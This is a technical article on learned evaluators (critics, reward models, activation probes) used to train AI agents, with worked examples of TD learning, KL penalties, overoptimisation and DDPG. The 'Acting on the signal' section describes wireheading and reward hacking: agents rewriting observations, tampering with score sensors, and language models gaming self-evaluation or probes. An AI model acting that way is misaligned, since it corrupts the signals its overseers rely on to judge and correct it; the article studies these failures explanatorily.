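# Learned evaluators of internal states as training signals for AI agents

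## How a learned evaluator can train an actor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a number that rates how well it is doing. For some tasks, a programmer can write the rule that produces the number, such as one point for each game won. For many others, nobody knows how to write the rule, or the number comes too late for the system to learn much from it. Engineers then train a second model, called a learned evaluator, to supply the ratings. The actor is the part of the system that the evaluator trains or steers, and it picks moves or writes text. Researchers have built such pairs since the 1980s, when the evaluators were small "adaptive critics" attached to simple controllers. By 2026, some evaluators used the numbers inside a large language model to produce ratings that served as the model's reward.

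An actor trained this way learns to score well. Whether it also learns what its designers wanted depends on how the evaluator scores the inputs the actor produces, which may be very different from those used to test the evaluator.

### Actor, reward and critic

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as its first example. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The actor, also called the policy and written π, is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in a given state. At first it flips the switch at random. Over many episodes, the actions that led to more reward become more likely.

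Switching the heater on in a cold room earns nothing at that moment; the points come later, once the room has warmed. So the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

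A critic, or value function, is an evaluator that predicts the return. Most critics learn by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument" and illustrates the need for it with a communications network, where a reward of 5 may be excellent during congestion and terrible otherwise. The actor therefore learns from the advantage, which is the difference between what an action brings and the critic's prediction for that state. The advantage is defined as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from state s and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the actor first takes action a there. A positive advantage makes the action more probable, so an error in the critic can make a bad action more probable.

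A reward model supplies the reward itself, usually after training on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. According to Lambert, a reward model estimates how good a whole answer is, while a value function estimates how much reward is still to come. In the thermostat example, a critic would predict the future points, while a reward model might use a record of the occupants' complaints to determine whether the current temperature earns a point. The rewards an agent receives while acting in the real environment reveal when a critic's forecasts were too high, but finding a reward model's errors requires someone to collect fresh judgements.

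### Two meanings of "internal state"

Some evaluators rate an "internal state", and the phrase has two meanings. One is the condition of the agent's own body: a robot's battery charge, its temperature, the damage to a limb. Homeostatic reinforcement learning builds its reward from such quantities. Each has a set point, the level that the body needs, and the drive D measures how far the present reading lies from it. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines reward as the fall in drive that an action or event brings about. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives the same rule as a formula, here with k for its scaling constant:

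rₜ₊₁ = k(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

If D is the distance between the current charge and the set point, a robot with a set point of 80 per cent has a drive of 40 when its charge is 40 per cent. Recharging to 60 per cent reduces the drive to 20 and earns a reward of 20k.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argue that an animal's rewards always arise inside the animal. They consider the usual diagram, in which the learner's reward comes from the outside world, misleading because the learner's environment includes the rest of its own body. To test what a good internal reward looks like, they simulated an agent that lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, their measure of success, rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240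 reward functions, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalised thirst, and the best penalty was only 0.04, where rewards could range from −1 to 1. When a function made quenched thirst too rewarding, the agent drank enough but had low fitness.

Thirst in that experiment is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers want. A proxy can work better than the goal itself because it guides the learner towards steps that help only later, but it does harm when it is given too much weight.

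The other meaning of "internal state" is the numbers inside a neural network. A network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, and the number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. World models, which learn to predict what will happen next, often work with a compressed set of these numbers. *World Models* (2026), a survey, divides world models into a representation model, which turns an observation such as a video frame into a compact latent state, and a dynamics model, which predicts how that state will change after each action. A robot's "pain" signal is also a number in a computer, but its designers built it to represent damage, whereas researchers have to find out what training has made an activation encode.

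### What an evaluator can read

Many evaluators score outcomes, such as a finished answer, a final position or a proposed design. The reward models used to train chat assistants take a prompt and a complete answer and output one number. Discriminators, which learn to distinguish the actor's behaviour from examples of wanted behaviour, also commonly score outcomes.

An evaluator can also take a world model's latent state as input. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used this approach in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* to build Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. They first trained a world model on recorded video and actions. They then added small output networks, called heads, which predict the player's actions and the reward from the world model's representations. Finally, they added a value head as the critic and trained the policy head entirely inside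 the world model's predictions, where the reward head scored each imagined step. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded data for training, and obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The critic received no real rewards to correct it during this last stage, so success depended on how well the world model and the reward head had captured the game.

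The evaluator can also use a probe, a small model that detects a concept in another network's activations, to read the activations of the actor or a copy of it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Google's language model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Some probes estimated whether a factual claim was false. Others estimated whether an attempt to retract or correct the claim had succeeded, and their scores served as the reward. During training, the probes read the original model's activations as it processed the actor's text, so the actor could raise its score only through what it wrote.

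### How the score reaches the actor

The simplest method is reinforcement learning with the evaluator's score as the reward. The actor produces an answer or action, the evaluator scores it, and a learning algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat outputs that scored higher than expected. The algorithm needs only the score, so the evaluator can be any kind of program. The drawback is that a single score doesn't indicate how the output could be improved.

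A neural network's gradient supplies the hint. For a critic Q(s, a), calculus gives the direction in which a small change of action would raise the prediction fastest, and the chain rule carries this back to the actor's parameters θ:

∇θ Q(s, πθ(s)) = ∇θ πθ(s) · ∇ₐ Q(s, a), taken at a = πθ(s)

*Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) points out that the actor also influences the critic, by collecting the data the critic learns from.

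Gradients can pass through a world model as well. In *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the first Dreamer agent, the gradient of the predicted return flowed back through predicted values, rewards and states to the actions that produced them. Dreamer 4 instead uses trial and error inside the world model, and its actor learns only from the sign of each advantage. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) uses gradients again, on the grounds that they make updates less noisy, especially where the dynamics are smooth. According to *World Models*, inaccurate dynamics can produce gradients towards behaviour that works only inside the model.

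The score can also be used to choose among the actor's proposals without changing the actor. In planning, an agent uses a world model to predict where several courses of action would lead, scores the predictions and carries out the course with the highest score. In best-of-n selection, the actor writes n answers to one prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the user sees the top one. The same evaluator can be used for both training and selection. Prasad and colleagues used their probes as a reward during training and afterwards to pick the best of 32 attempted corrections. With both, the model was 58 per cent less likely to hallucinate, that is, to state false claims as fact.

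### The KL penalty

By any of these routes, the actor's behaviour moves towards whatever the evaluator rates highly, errors included. Designers often limit the movement by charging the actor for it. Training starts from a reference model whose behaviour is already sensible, and the objective becomes:

maximise E[r(x)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x) is the evaluator's score for an output x, E is the average over the actor's outputs, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the price of departing from it. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over the possible outputs:

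D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π_ref(x))

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it is asymmetric. Suppose there are two possible outputs and the reference model produces one of them 1 per cent of the time. If the actor produces that output 50 per cent of the time, the divergence is 1.61. If instead the reference model produces each output half the time and the actor produces one of them 1 per cent of the time, the divergence is only 0.64. The penalty is therefore largest when the actor adopts behaviour that the reference model almost never showed, for which the evaluator usually had the fewest training examples.

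*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that the KL penalty can be treated as part of the reward. The actor then maximises the average of r(x) − β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), so an output ten times as probable under the actor as under the reference model loses about 2.3β from its score.

Best-of-n selection has no β, but it also moves behaviour away from the reference model. The standard formula for this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for n = 4 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the bound can be loose. For example, if there are only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

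It is unclear how much the KL penalty helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that in their experiments the penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given KL distance from the starting model, actors trained with and without it scored equally well on a separate "gold-standard" evaluator. But Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce the damage at a given distance. Gao and colleagues' result is more direct evidence, though they warn that it may be sensitive to the training settings.

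### An accurate score that is unsafe to maximise

A small calculation shows the problem the penalty is meant to solve. An actor may choose any number a from 0 to 6, and the true value of its choice is u(a) = 4a − a². The designers do not know this formula, but they have measured the value at a = 0, 0.5 and 1. They fit a straight line to these points by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. The resulting evaluator is roughly 0.08 + 3a.

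| Choice a | Evaluator's prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3.08 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.08 | 4 |
| 3 | 9.08 | 3 |
| 4 | 12.08 | 0 |
| 6 | 18.08 | −12 |

The error is below 0.17 at all three measured points. But the line keeps rising beyond them, so an actor that maximises it picks a = 6, where the predicted value is about 18 and the true value is −12. The best choice was a = 2, with a true value of 4.

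An actor that follows the gradient gets there gradually. Starting from a = 1 with a step size of 0.1, it moves by 0.3 each time, because the line's slope is 3 everywhere. For the first three steps, the prediction and the true value rise together. On the fourth, the actor passes a = 2, and from then on the true value falls while the prediction keeps rising at the same rate, so the gradient doesn't show the change. This is called overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that the true goal stops improving or gets worse.

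Selecting the candidate with the highest predicted value can also lower the true value when there are too many candidates. If the n candidates are random numbers between 0 and 3, the evaluator always prefers the largest. The chosen candidate's true value averages 3.0 for n = 1, 3.6 for n = 4 and about 3.06 for n = 100, while its average predicted value rises from 4.6 to 7.3 to 9.0. The fall in true value is mild because selection can't go outside the range of the candidates. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* cites a similar theoretical result, that best-of-n overoptimises for large n when the reward model's error is fixed.

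A KL penalty helps if its weight, β, is set well. Suppose the reference model's choices follow a normal distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and training can move only the centre, m. The divergence is then 2(m − 0.5)², and the penalised optimum is at m = 0.5 + 3/(4β). A β of 0.5 puts the actor exactly at the best choice, 2. A β of 1 stops it short at 1.25, and a β of 0.25 lets it reach 3.5, where the true value has fallen to 1.75. To pick the right β, the designers would need to know the true values beyond a = 1, which they don't.

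The problem arises from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which a model was trained and those it meets in use. A model can be accurate on average over past inputs and still greatly overestimate particular inputs, which a search for the highest prediction can then select. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem when a model fitted to old designs is used to find new ones. Optimising the model's predictions can drive the search into regions where the model is unreliable. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised actor does get better at earning the score, but a higher score no longer reflects progress towards the goal.

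Fitting a quadratic curve to the same three points, instead of a straight line, would have recovered u exactly, but many wrong curves also fit those points. For example, the function u(a) + a(a − 0.5)(a − 1) passes through all three and predicts 153 at a = 6. Prasad and colleagues raise this problem for reward models, where a highly flexible model can learn many different rules that agree on limited data, and they count the simplicity of their probes as a safeguard. Simplicity narrows the choice of rules but does not ensure that the right one is among them, as the straight line shows.

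Fresh measurements help more, but not immediately. If the designers measure the value at a = 6 and refit the line to all four points, the line slopes downwards and the actor jumps to a = 0, where the predicted value is 2.6 and the true value is 0. A critic that learns while its actor acts gets such corrections continually, but it also needs a functional form flexible enough to use them.

When no new measurements are possible, designers can train the evaluator to score designs conservatively. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) trains the evaluator to give a lower bound on a design's true value in the region that gradient ascent can reach from the data in a fixed number of steps. The search then starts from the best known design and takes only that many steps, so it stays where the bound is meant to hold.

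### Acting on the signal

In the example, the actor earns a high score by making a choice that the evaluator rates wrongly. An agent might also interfere with the rating itself, which is known as wireheading. The term comes from experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses a formal version by Ring and Orseau, the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An agent that maximises reward gets the maximum of 1 by using the box and a lower average, r, without it. If the agent assigns probability p to the box's existence, using it is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). With r = 0.5, using the box is worth more once p exceeds two thirds, and exploration can bring p arbitrarily close to 1.

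*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a plainer case of wireheading, in which a board-game program tampers with the sensor that counts the score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes wireheading as a form of reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in a reward, but argues that it needs its own remedy. Designers can address ordinary reward hacking with a reward that captures the goal better, but to prevent wireheading they need an architecture in which the agent has no control over its reward signal. For example, a robot rewarded for a high battery reading can recharge or tamper with the gauge's wiring, and a more careful definition of "charged" does not prevent the tampering. Wireheading is harder to distinguish when the reward comes from a probe on the actor's own activations, because training changes the numbers that the probe reads.

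## The first critics and simulated pain and pleasure, 1959 to 1997

A player can lose a game of checkers on the fortieth move because of a mistake on the tenth. The result comes only at the end and doesn't show which move caused the loss. This is the problem of delayed reward, also called temporal credit assignment, and the first learned evaluators were attempts to solve it.

### Samuel's checkers program

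Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program for the IBM 704 that chose its moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves. It scored the positions at the end of each line of play and then worked backwards, assuming that it would always pick the branch with the highest score and its opponent the branch with the lowest. The score was a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. In its most advanced form, the program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and learned the size and sign of each weight from experience.

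To improve the weights, Samuel needed a measure of how good a position was, but the only one available was the score he wanted to improve. The quality of a program's scoring matters less the further ahead it looks, so a score carried back from several moves ahead is a better guide than one computed from the current board. At each move, the program compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the score carried back to the present one, and Samuel called the difference delta. If a position had scored 4 and the later look-ahead gave 7, delta was 3, and the earlier score had probably been too low. The program then tended to give more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it.

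A rule that only makes successive scores agree can be satisfied by scoring every position zero, which is useless. Samuel's program could not do this because he included one more feature, the piece advantage, that it could not adjust. He noted that reversing the sign of this term would make the program play give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and that learning would then only make it better at losing them.

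An earlier version of the program, which memorised positions, had trouble finishing games from winning positions. With two kings against one, every path led to a win, so nothing in the scores favoured the shortest. Samuel fixed this by reducing each score slightly for every move the program carried it back. The discount factor γ has the same effect in later systems.

The program trained by playing against itself. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights after each move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. When Alpha failed to win a set number of times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a poor solution. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who programmed it.

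### The adaptive critic and the balanced pole

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used a learned evaluator to train a separate actor. The system had to balance a pole hinged to a cart on a short track. At each step it read the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force. The only feedback was a failure signal of −1 when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track, and thousands of steps could pass without one.

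The system had two parts. The "associative search element" was the actor. It held a weight for each region of the possible readings. It added random noise to the current region's weight and pushed the cart right if the total was zero or more, and left otherwise. It also kept a fading record of the regions the cart had recently passed through and the pushes made there, so that a later signal could still change the corresponding weights. The "adaptive critic element" learned to predict failure, and changes in its predictions gave the actor a rating at every step.

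Barto and colleagues compared their system with BOXES, an earlier program by Donald Michie and Roger Chambers that learned only when a trial ended in failure. Their system balanced the pole for more than 60,000 steps within 100 trials, whereas Michie and Chambers had reported 72,000 steps after 600 trials. In *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* (1987), Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal measured the critic's contribution by running the same actor ten times with it and ten times without. After 100 trials, the actor lasted an average of 1,578 steps alone and 131,297 with the critic.

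Rosen and colleagues also tried providing feedback between failures without a critic, by rewarding the actor for returning to a state it had already visited in the same trial, with more reward for quicker returns. That version averaged 400,736 steps, although they had not tuned any of the systems. The rule suits balancing, where repeating the same states counts as success, but it would be a poor guide in a task that requires reaching a particular state. The adaptive critic does not require knowing in advance whether returning to earlier states is good. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, found that the 1983 system, which used an adaptive critic, also improved with practice on a real pole.

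### The temporal-difference error

The critic learns from the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and r is the reward that follows it. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.9, V(s) = 2 and V(s′) = 3. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic raises V(s) by 0.17, to 2.17.

Samuel's delta compared two scores. The TD error also includes the reward received, which rules out the useless solution of predicting zero everywhere. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains why one prediction can usefully correct another. The target r + γV(s′) tends to be more accurate than V(s) because it contains one new piece of real data, so the process is like "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". Predictions that satisfy V(s) = r + γV(s′) at every step are correct, and the method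 reaches them under fairly general conditions if the actor's behaviour stays fixed while the critic learns.

The actor also learns from δ, which estimates the chosen action's advantage. In Barto's version, each action has a weight, and the actor changes only the chosen action's weight, by its learning rate times δ. In the example, a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the weight by 0.17. If there were two actions with equal weights before the update, and the actor converted weights to probabilities by the usual exponential rule, the chosen action's probability would rise from 50 to about 54 per cent.

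The pole-balancer learned this way during the long stretches when r was zero. If the critic predicts −0.8 when the pole is leaning badly and −0.2 when it is nearly upright, a push that takes the cart from the first state to the second produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.8 = 0.62. The actor then becomes more likely to repeat the push, even though the environment gave no reward.

Errors in the critic's estimates also cause wrong changes to the actor. If the true value of s′ in the first example were 1 instead of 3, the error should have been −0.1, and the actor should have made the action slightly less likely instead of more likely. The rewards that follow the next visit to s′ will begin to correct the critic, but only after the actor has made the wrong change.

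### Pain and pleasure units

A TD error rates an action but does not show how to improve it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990), Schmidhuber used a learned model of the environment to find the direction of improvement. His system had two recurrent neural networks, whose feedback connections let earlier inputs influence later outputs. One network, the controller, chose the actions. Besides ordinary inputs, it had special input units for pain and pleasure, each with a fixed desired value, such as zero for pain. The other network, the world model, learned to predict all the controller's next inputs, including pain and pleasure, from the controller's current inputs and action.

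Training the controller meant reducing the sum of the squared differences between the pain and pleasure readings and their desired values:

Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ(t))²

Here rᵢ(t) is the reading of unit i at time t and cᵢ is its desired value. Reducing this sum by gradient descent requires knowing how each reading would change if the controller acted differently. The environment doesn't supply that information, so Schmidhuber took it from the model by passing gradients back through the model's predictions to the controller's weights. Suppose a pain unit reads 0.5 and the model's predicted pain falls by 0.2 for each unit of extra force. The correction to the force is proportional to (0 − 0.5) × (−0.2) = 0.1, so the controller pushes harder. The reading of 0.5 is measured, but the slope of −0.2 is the model's estimate. If that estimate had the wrong sign, the controller would change the force in the direction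 that increases pain.

An inaccurate model's slopes can still point the right way, and Schmidhuber cites Michael Jordan's observation that a controller can improve with an imperfect model. He was more worried about both networks learning at once. The controller's new behaviour can lead the model to overwrite what it had learned about older situations. The two networks can also reach a deadlock, in which the controller repeats one action because a faulty model predicts nothing better, and the model is never trained on the alternatives that would correct it. Training the model first on random actions avoids the deadlock, but such a system fails once the environment changes significantly. Schmidhuber instead made the controller's actions partly random and let training adjust the amount of randomness.

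Two of his students tested the design, with mixed results. In the first task, the controller had to imitate a flip-flop, a simple memory circuit, and received a "pain" signal whenever its output was wrong. In cybertronai's *flip-flop*, a modern re-creation, the controller's listed inputs at each step are three event flags, a constant and the pain signal. Of 30 runs, 20 reached an acceptable solution in under a million steps. The second task was pole-balancing without velocity readings, so the controller had to infer motion from earlier inputs. Its balancing time rose from about 25 steps to more than 1,000 in some trials, but it never balanced the pole indefinitely. The best results came when the experimenters replaced the learned model with the exact equations of motion.

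Schmidhuber also combined the model with an adaptive critic that predicted several kinds of future pain separately. The pole-balancing task had four kinds, one for hitting each end of the track and two for the pole falling. In all five runs, the system balanced the pole for more than 30,000 steps in a single trial within 750 failures. The longest trial in Charles Anderson's earlier work lasted about 29,000 steps and came after more than 7,000 failures. Schmidhuber's critic rated a state together with an action, so its gradient could show how to change the action. Later actors trained through critics and world models use this idea on a larger scale.

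### Rewarding a model's mistakes

Random actions are a slow way to find out where a model is wrong. In 1990 Schmidhuber proposed giving the controller extra reward whenever the model's prediction was wrong, so that it would learn to seek situations the model predicts badly. As the model improves on a situation, the reward there shrinks and the controller moves on to others. In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2019) calls this adversarial curiosity, because the controller maximises the prediction error that the model minimises.

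The reward is flawed because it is the model's prediction error, which a controller can keep high without learning anything. A room might contain a fair coin and a machine that follows a simple rule. If heads and tails are scored as 1 and 0, the model's best prediction for the coin is always 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. Its error on the machine might also start at 0.25, but it falls towards zero as the model learns the rule. The controller will therefore end up tossing the coin forever. Schmidhuber's example is an agent stuck in front of a television that shows white noise.

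Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, changed the reward from the model's error to the improvement in its reliability. The coin then produces no reward on average, because the model never gets better at predicting it, while the machine produces reward until the model has learned to predict it. To measure improvement, he added a third network that learned to predict the size of the model's errors, and rewarded the controller for changes in that network's output. In a simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed fixed rules, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. He reported no comparison with the 1990 version, so the experiment is stronger evidence for directed exploration than for the new reward.

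Other designs of the 1990s addressed the same problem. A 1995 design rewarded the controller by the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities before and after each experience, which is large only when the experience changes the model. In Schmidhuber's 1997 design, two policies within one agent proposed small experiments and bet on the outcomes, and the winner received reward taken from the loser. Neither policy could keep gaining reward from an outcome that both could predict.

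### Dopamine neurons

While engineers were refining the critic, neuroscientists were recording a similar signal in monkeys. Barto's 1995 paper discusses experiments by Wolfram Schultz in which a monkey reached for food and put it in its mouth. Suppose the food is worth 1, γ is close to 1, and the critic starts by predicting zero at every moment. The first time the monkey succeeds, the only TD error is 1, when it tastes the food. If the critic then raises its prediction to 0.5 for the moment just before the taste, the next success produces an error of 0.5 at that earlier moment and 0.5 at the taste. With practice, the error moves back to the first reliable sign that food is coming, and it stays there if the monkey can't predict when that sign will appear.

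Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that the firing of dopamine neurons follows this pattern. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the burst came at the cue, and the juice caused no change in firing. If the experimenters withheld the juice after the cue, firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due. This matches the formula, which gives an error of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when the prediction is 1 and no reward comes.

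Dopamine firing in these experiments therefore tracked the error in predicting reward, since a fully expected reward produced no burst. This resemblance to the critic's error signal does not establish that the brain contains an actor and a critic like those of 1983. Barto had warned that it is misleading to equate the actor with a whole animal and the critic with something outside it. He thought an animal probably has many such subsystems. In his account, each critic has a fixed part, wired in by evolution, that supplies the reward r, and an adaptive part that learns to predict it. Some recent proposals for AI motivation use the same division.

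### Reward as the reduction of a drive

The TD error leaves open what the fixed part should measure. One answer is the homeostatic drive, the body's distance from its set points. As Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out, homeostatic theories of motivation have historically competed with the view that behaviour maximises reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined the two by rewarding any fall in the drive. Their drive D takes in several bodily quantities hᵢ, each with its own set point hᵢ*:

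D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. For a single quantity, with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. If the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 2, an animal at 6 has a drive of 16, which the meal reduces to 4, for a reward of 12. An animal at 8 has a drive of 4, which the same meal reduces to 0, for a reward of 4. An animal already at 10 would overshoot to 12 and receive −4. Unlike a fixed number of points per meal, this reward is larger when the animal is hungrier and negative when the meal moves it further from the set point.

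Keramati and Gutkin also showed that maximising this reward and staying near the set points are the same objective when γ is below 1. Each reward is rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁, and adding up the discounted rewards gives:

Σ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the total reward can increase only if later drives stay low. An animal therefore can't increase its total reward by starving itself to make the next meal more rewarding. Falling from 8 to 6 gives a reward of −12, and the meal that reverses the fall gives 12 one step later, which is discounted to 10.8 at γ = 0.9. Schmidhuber's pain units, with their fixed desired values, had given his controller a similar target without expressing it as a reward.

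More recent work has made an agent's drive depend on another agent's condition as well as its own. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated agents learned to help a partner only when the partner's condition directly affected their own internal state, and not when they could merely observe that condition.

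## Following the critic's gradient, from 2014

The pole-balancer of 1983 could only push left or right. A robot arm must set the force of every motor at once, and each force can be any number within a range. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) points out that an arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions even with only three settings per motor. Fine control needs many more settings, and comparing the critic's predictions for all of them at every step would take too long. Instead, an actor can use the critic's gradient to find a small change to its current action that raises the predicted value. Schmidhuber's 1990 controller had used gradients from a world model in a similar way. After 2014 the method spread to much larger networks, and researchers began to measure how much errors in the critics misled the actors.

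### The deterministic policy gradient

Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014) proved in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* that if an actor always chooses the same action in the same state, the gradient of its average return is the chain-rule product ∇θ πθ(s) · ∇ₐ Q(s, a), averaged over the states it visits. For example, suppose an actor with a single weight θ applies a force a = θs. In state s = 2 with θ = 0.5, the force is 1, and it rises by 2 for each unit of θ. If the critic's predicted value rises by 3 for each extra unit of force, the gradient is 3 × 2 = 6. With a learning rate of 0.01, θ rises to 0.56 and the force to 1.12, which raises the predicted value by about 0.36.

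Silver and colleagues showed that the formula needs no extra term for the effect of θ on which states the actor reaches later, provided that Q is the true expected return. Researchers had previously believed that this gradient did not exist, or that computing it required a model of the environment.

Older policy-gradient methods use actors that choose actions at random from a range and learn from which ones did better. They need more samples as the number of action variables grows. Silver and colleagues compared this approach with their deterministic method on a simple problem in which each action was a list of 50 numbers, and the deterministic method did better by several orders of magnitude. It also learned to control a simulated octopus arm with 20 action variables, reaching a good solution in all ten training runs. An actor that never varies its actions can't discover better ones, so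 the researchers added random noise to the actions while collecting experience.

The theorem assumes the true Q, but a real actor has only a learned critic. Silver and colleagues warned that a learned critic's gradient may not point toward higher value. A critic can predict values accurately and still get their slopes badly wrong. For example, if every action is worth 0 and the critic predicts 0.01 × sin(100a), its error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope swings between −1 and 1. Silver and colleagues described a class of simple critics that would preserve the correct gradient if they could be fitted to the true slopes. Because the true slopes are hard to observe, they trained these critics with ordinary temporal-difference methods, which meet that condition only approximately.

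### One training loop in DDPG

Lillicrap and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks and called the result deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG. The plain version was unstable. They fixed this mainly with two devices from the Deep Q-Network, a program that had learned to play Atari video games: a memory of past experience and slow-moving copies of the networks. One pass through the training loop goes as follows:

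1. The actor computes an action for the current state s, and the program adds noise to it.
2. The agent carries out the noisy action a. The program stores s, a, the reward r and the next state s′ in a memory, the replay buffer, which drops its oldest entries when it is full.
3. The program draws a random batch of stored steps. Consecutive steps resemble one another, so a random batch gives the networks more varied examples.
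4. For each step in the batch, the program computes a target value, y = r + γQ′(s′, π′(s′)). Q′ and π′ are the slow-moving copies of the critic and the actor, known as target networks.
5. The program adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a))².
6. It adjusts the actor along the critic's gradient, averaged over the batch.
7. It moves each target network a small fraction τ of the way towards the network that it copies.

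If r = 1, γ = 0.99 and the target critic predicts 10 for the next state, then y = 10.9. If the critic had predicted 10, the update would raise its prediction slightly. Without the target networks, the critic's own predictions would help set its targets, so each update would immediately change the targets too. If τ is 0.005, a target network needs about 138 updates to close half the gap to a network whose weights stay fixed.

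The rewards enter the loop only in steps 4 and 5. In step 6 the actor learns about the environment only through the critic's predictions.

DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks with the same settings, including walking, grasping and driving. Lillicrap and colleagues scored it on a scale where random actions score 0 and a planner with full knowledge of the simulated physics scores 1. Some runs beat the planner, even when the actor's only input was images. They also compared the critic's predictions with the returns the actor received. The predictions were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, although the actor could still learn to behave well there.

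### How an actor finds its critic's errors

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, all worth exactly 0. The critic's estimate for each has an independent random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is too high by about 1.5 on average, because choosing the highest estimate selects for positive error. With 100 such actions, the average overestimate rises to about 2.5.

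Temporal-difference learning then passes the error on, because the estimate for the next state becomes part of the target for the current one. Let b be the average overestimate across all states. If the errors in each state are independent and newly drawn each round, the next targets are too high by γ(b + 1.54), and b settles where it equals that amount. This gives about 14 for γ = 0.9 and 152 for γ = 0.99, even though the environment never gives any reward. Real critics' errors are not independent in this way, so the figures only illustrate how strongly a long horizon can amplify a small bias.

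An actor that follows a gradient doesn't compare all the actions, so it was unclear whether it would suffer from the same bias. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that it can. In their proof, two copies of an actor each take one small step of equal size, the first along the critic's gradient and the second along the true gradient. The critic rates the first copy at least as highly as the second, although the first is actually no better and may be worse. The critic therefore overrates the first copy unless it underrates the second.

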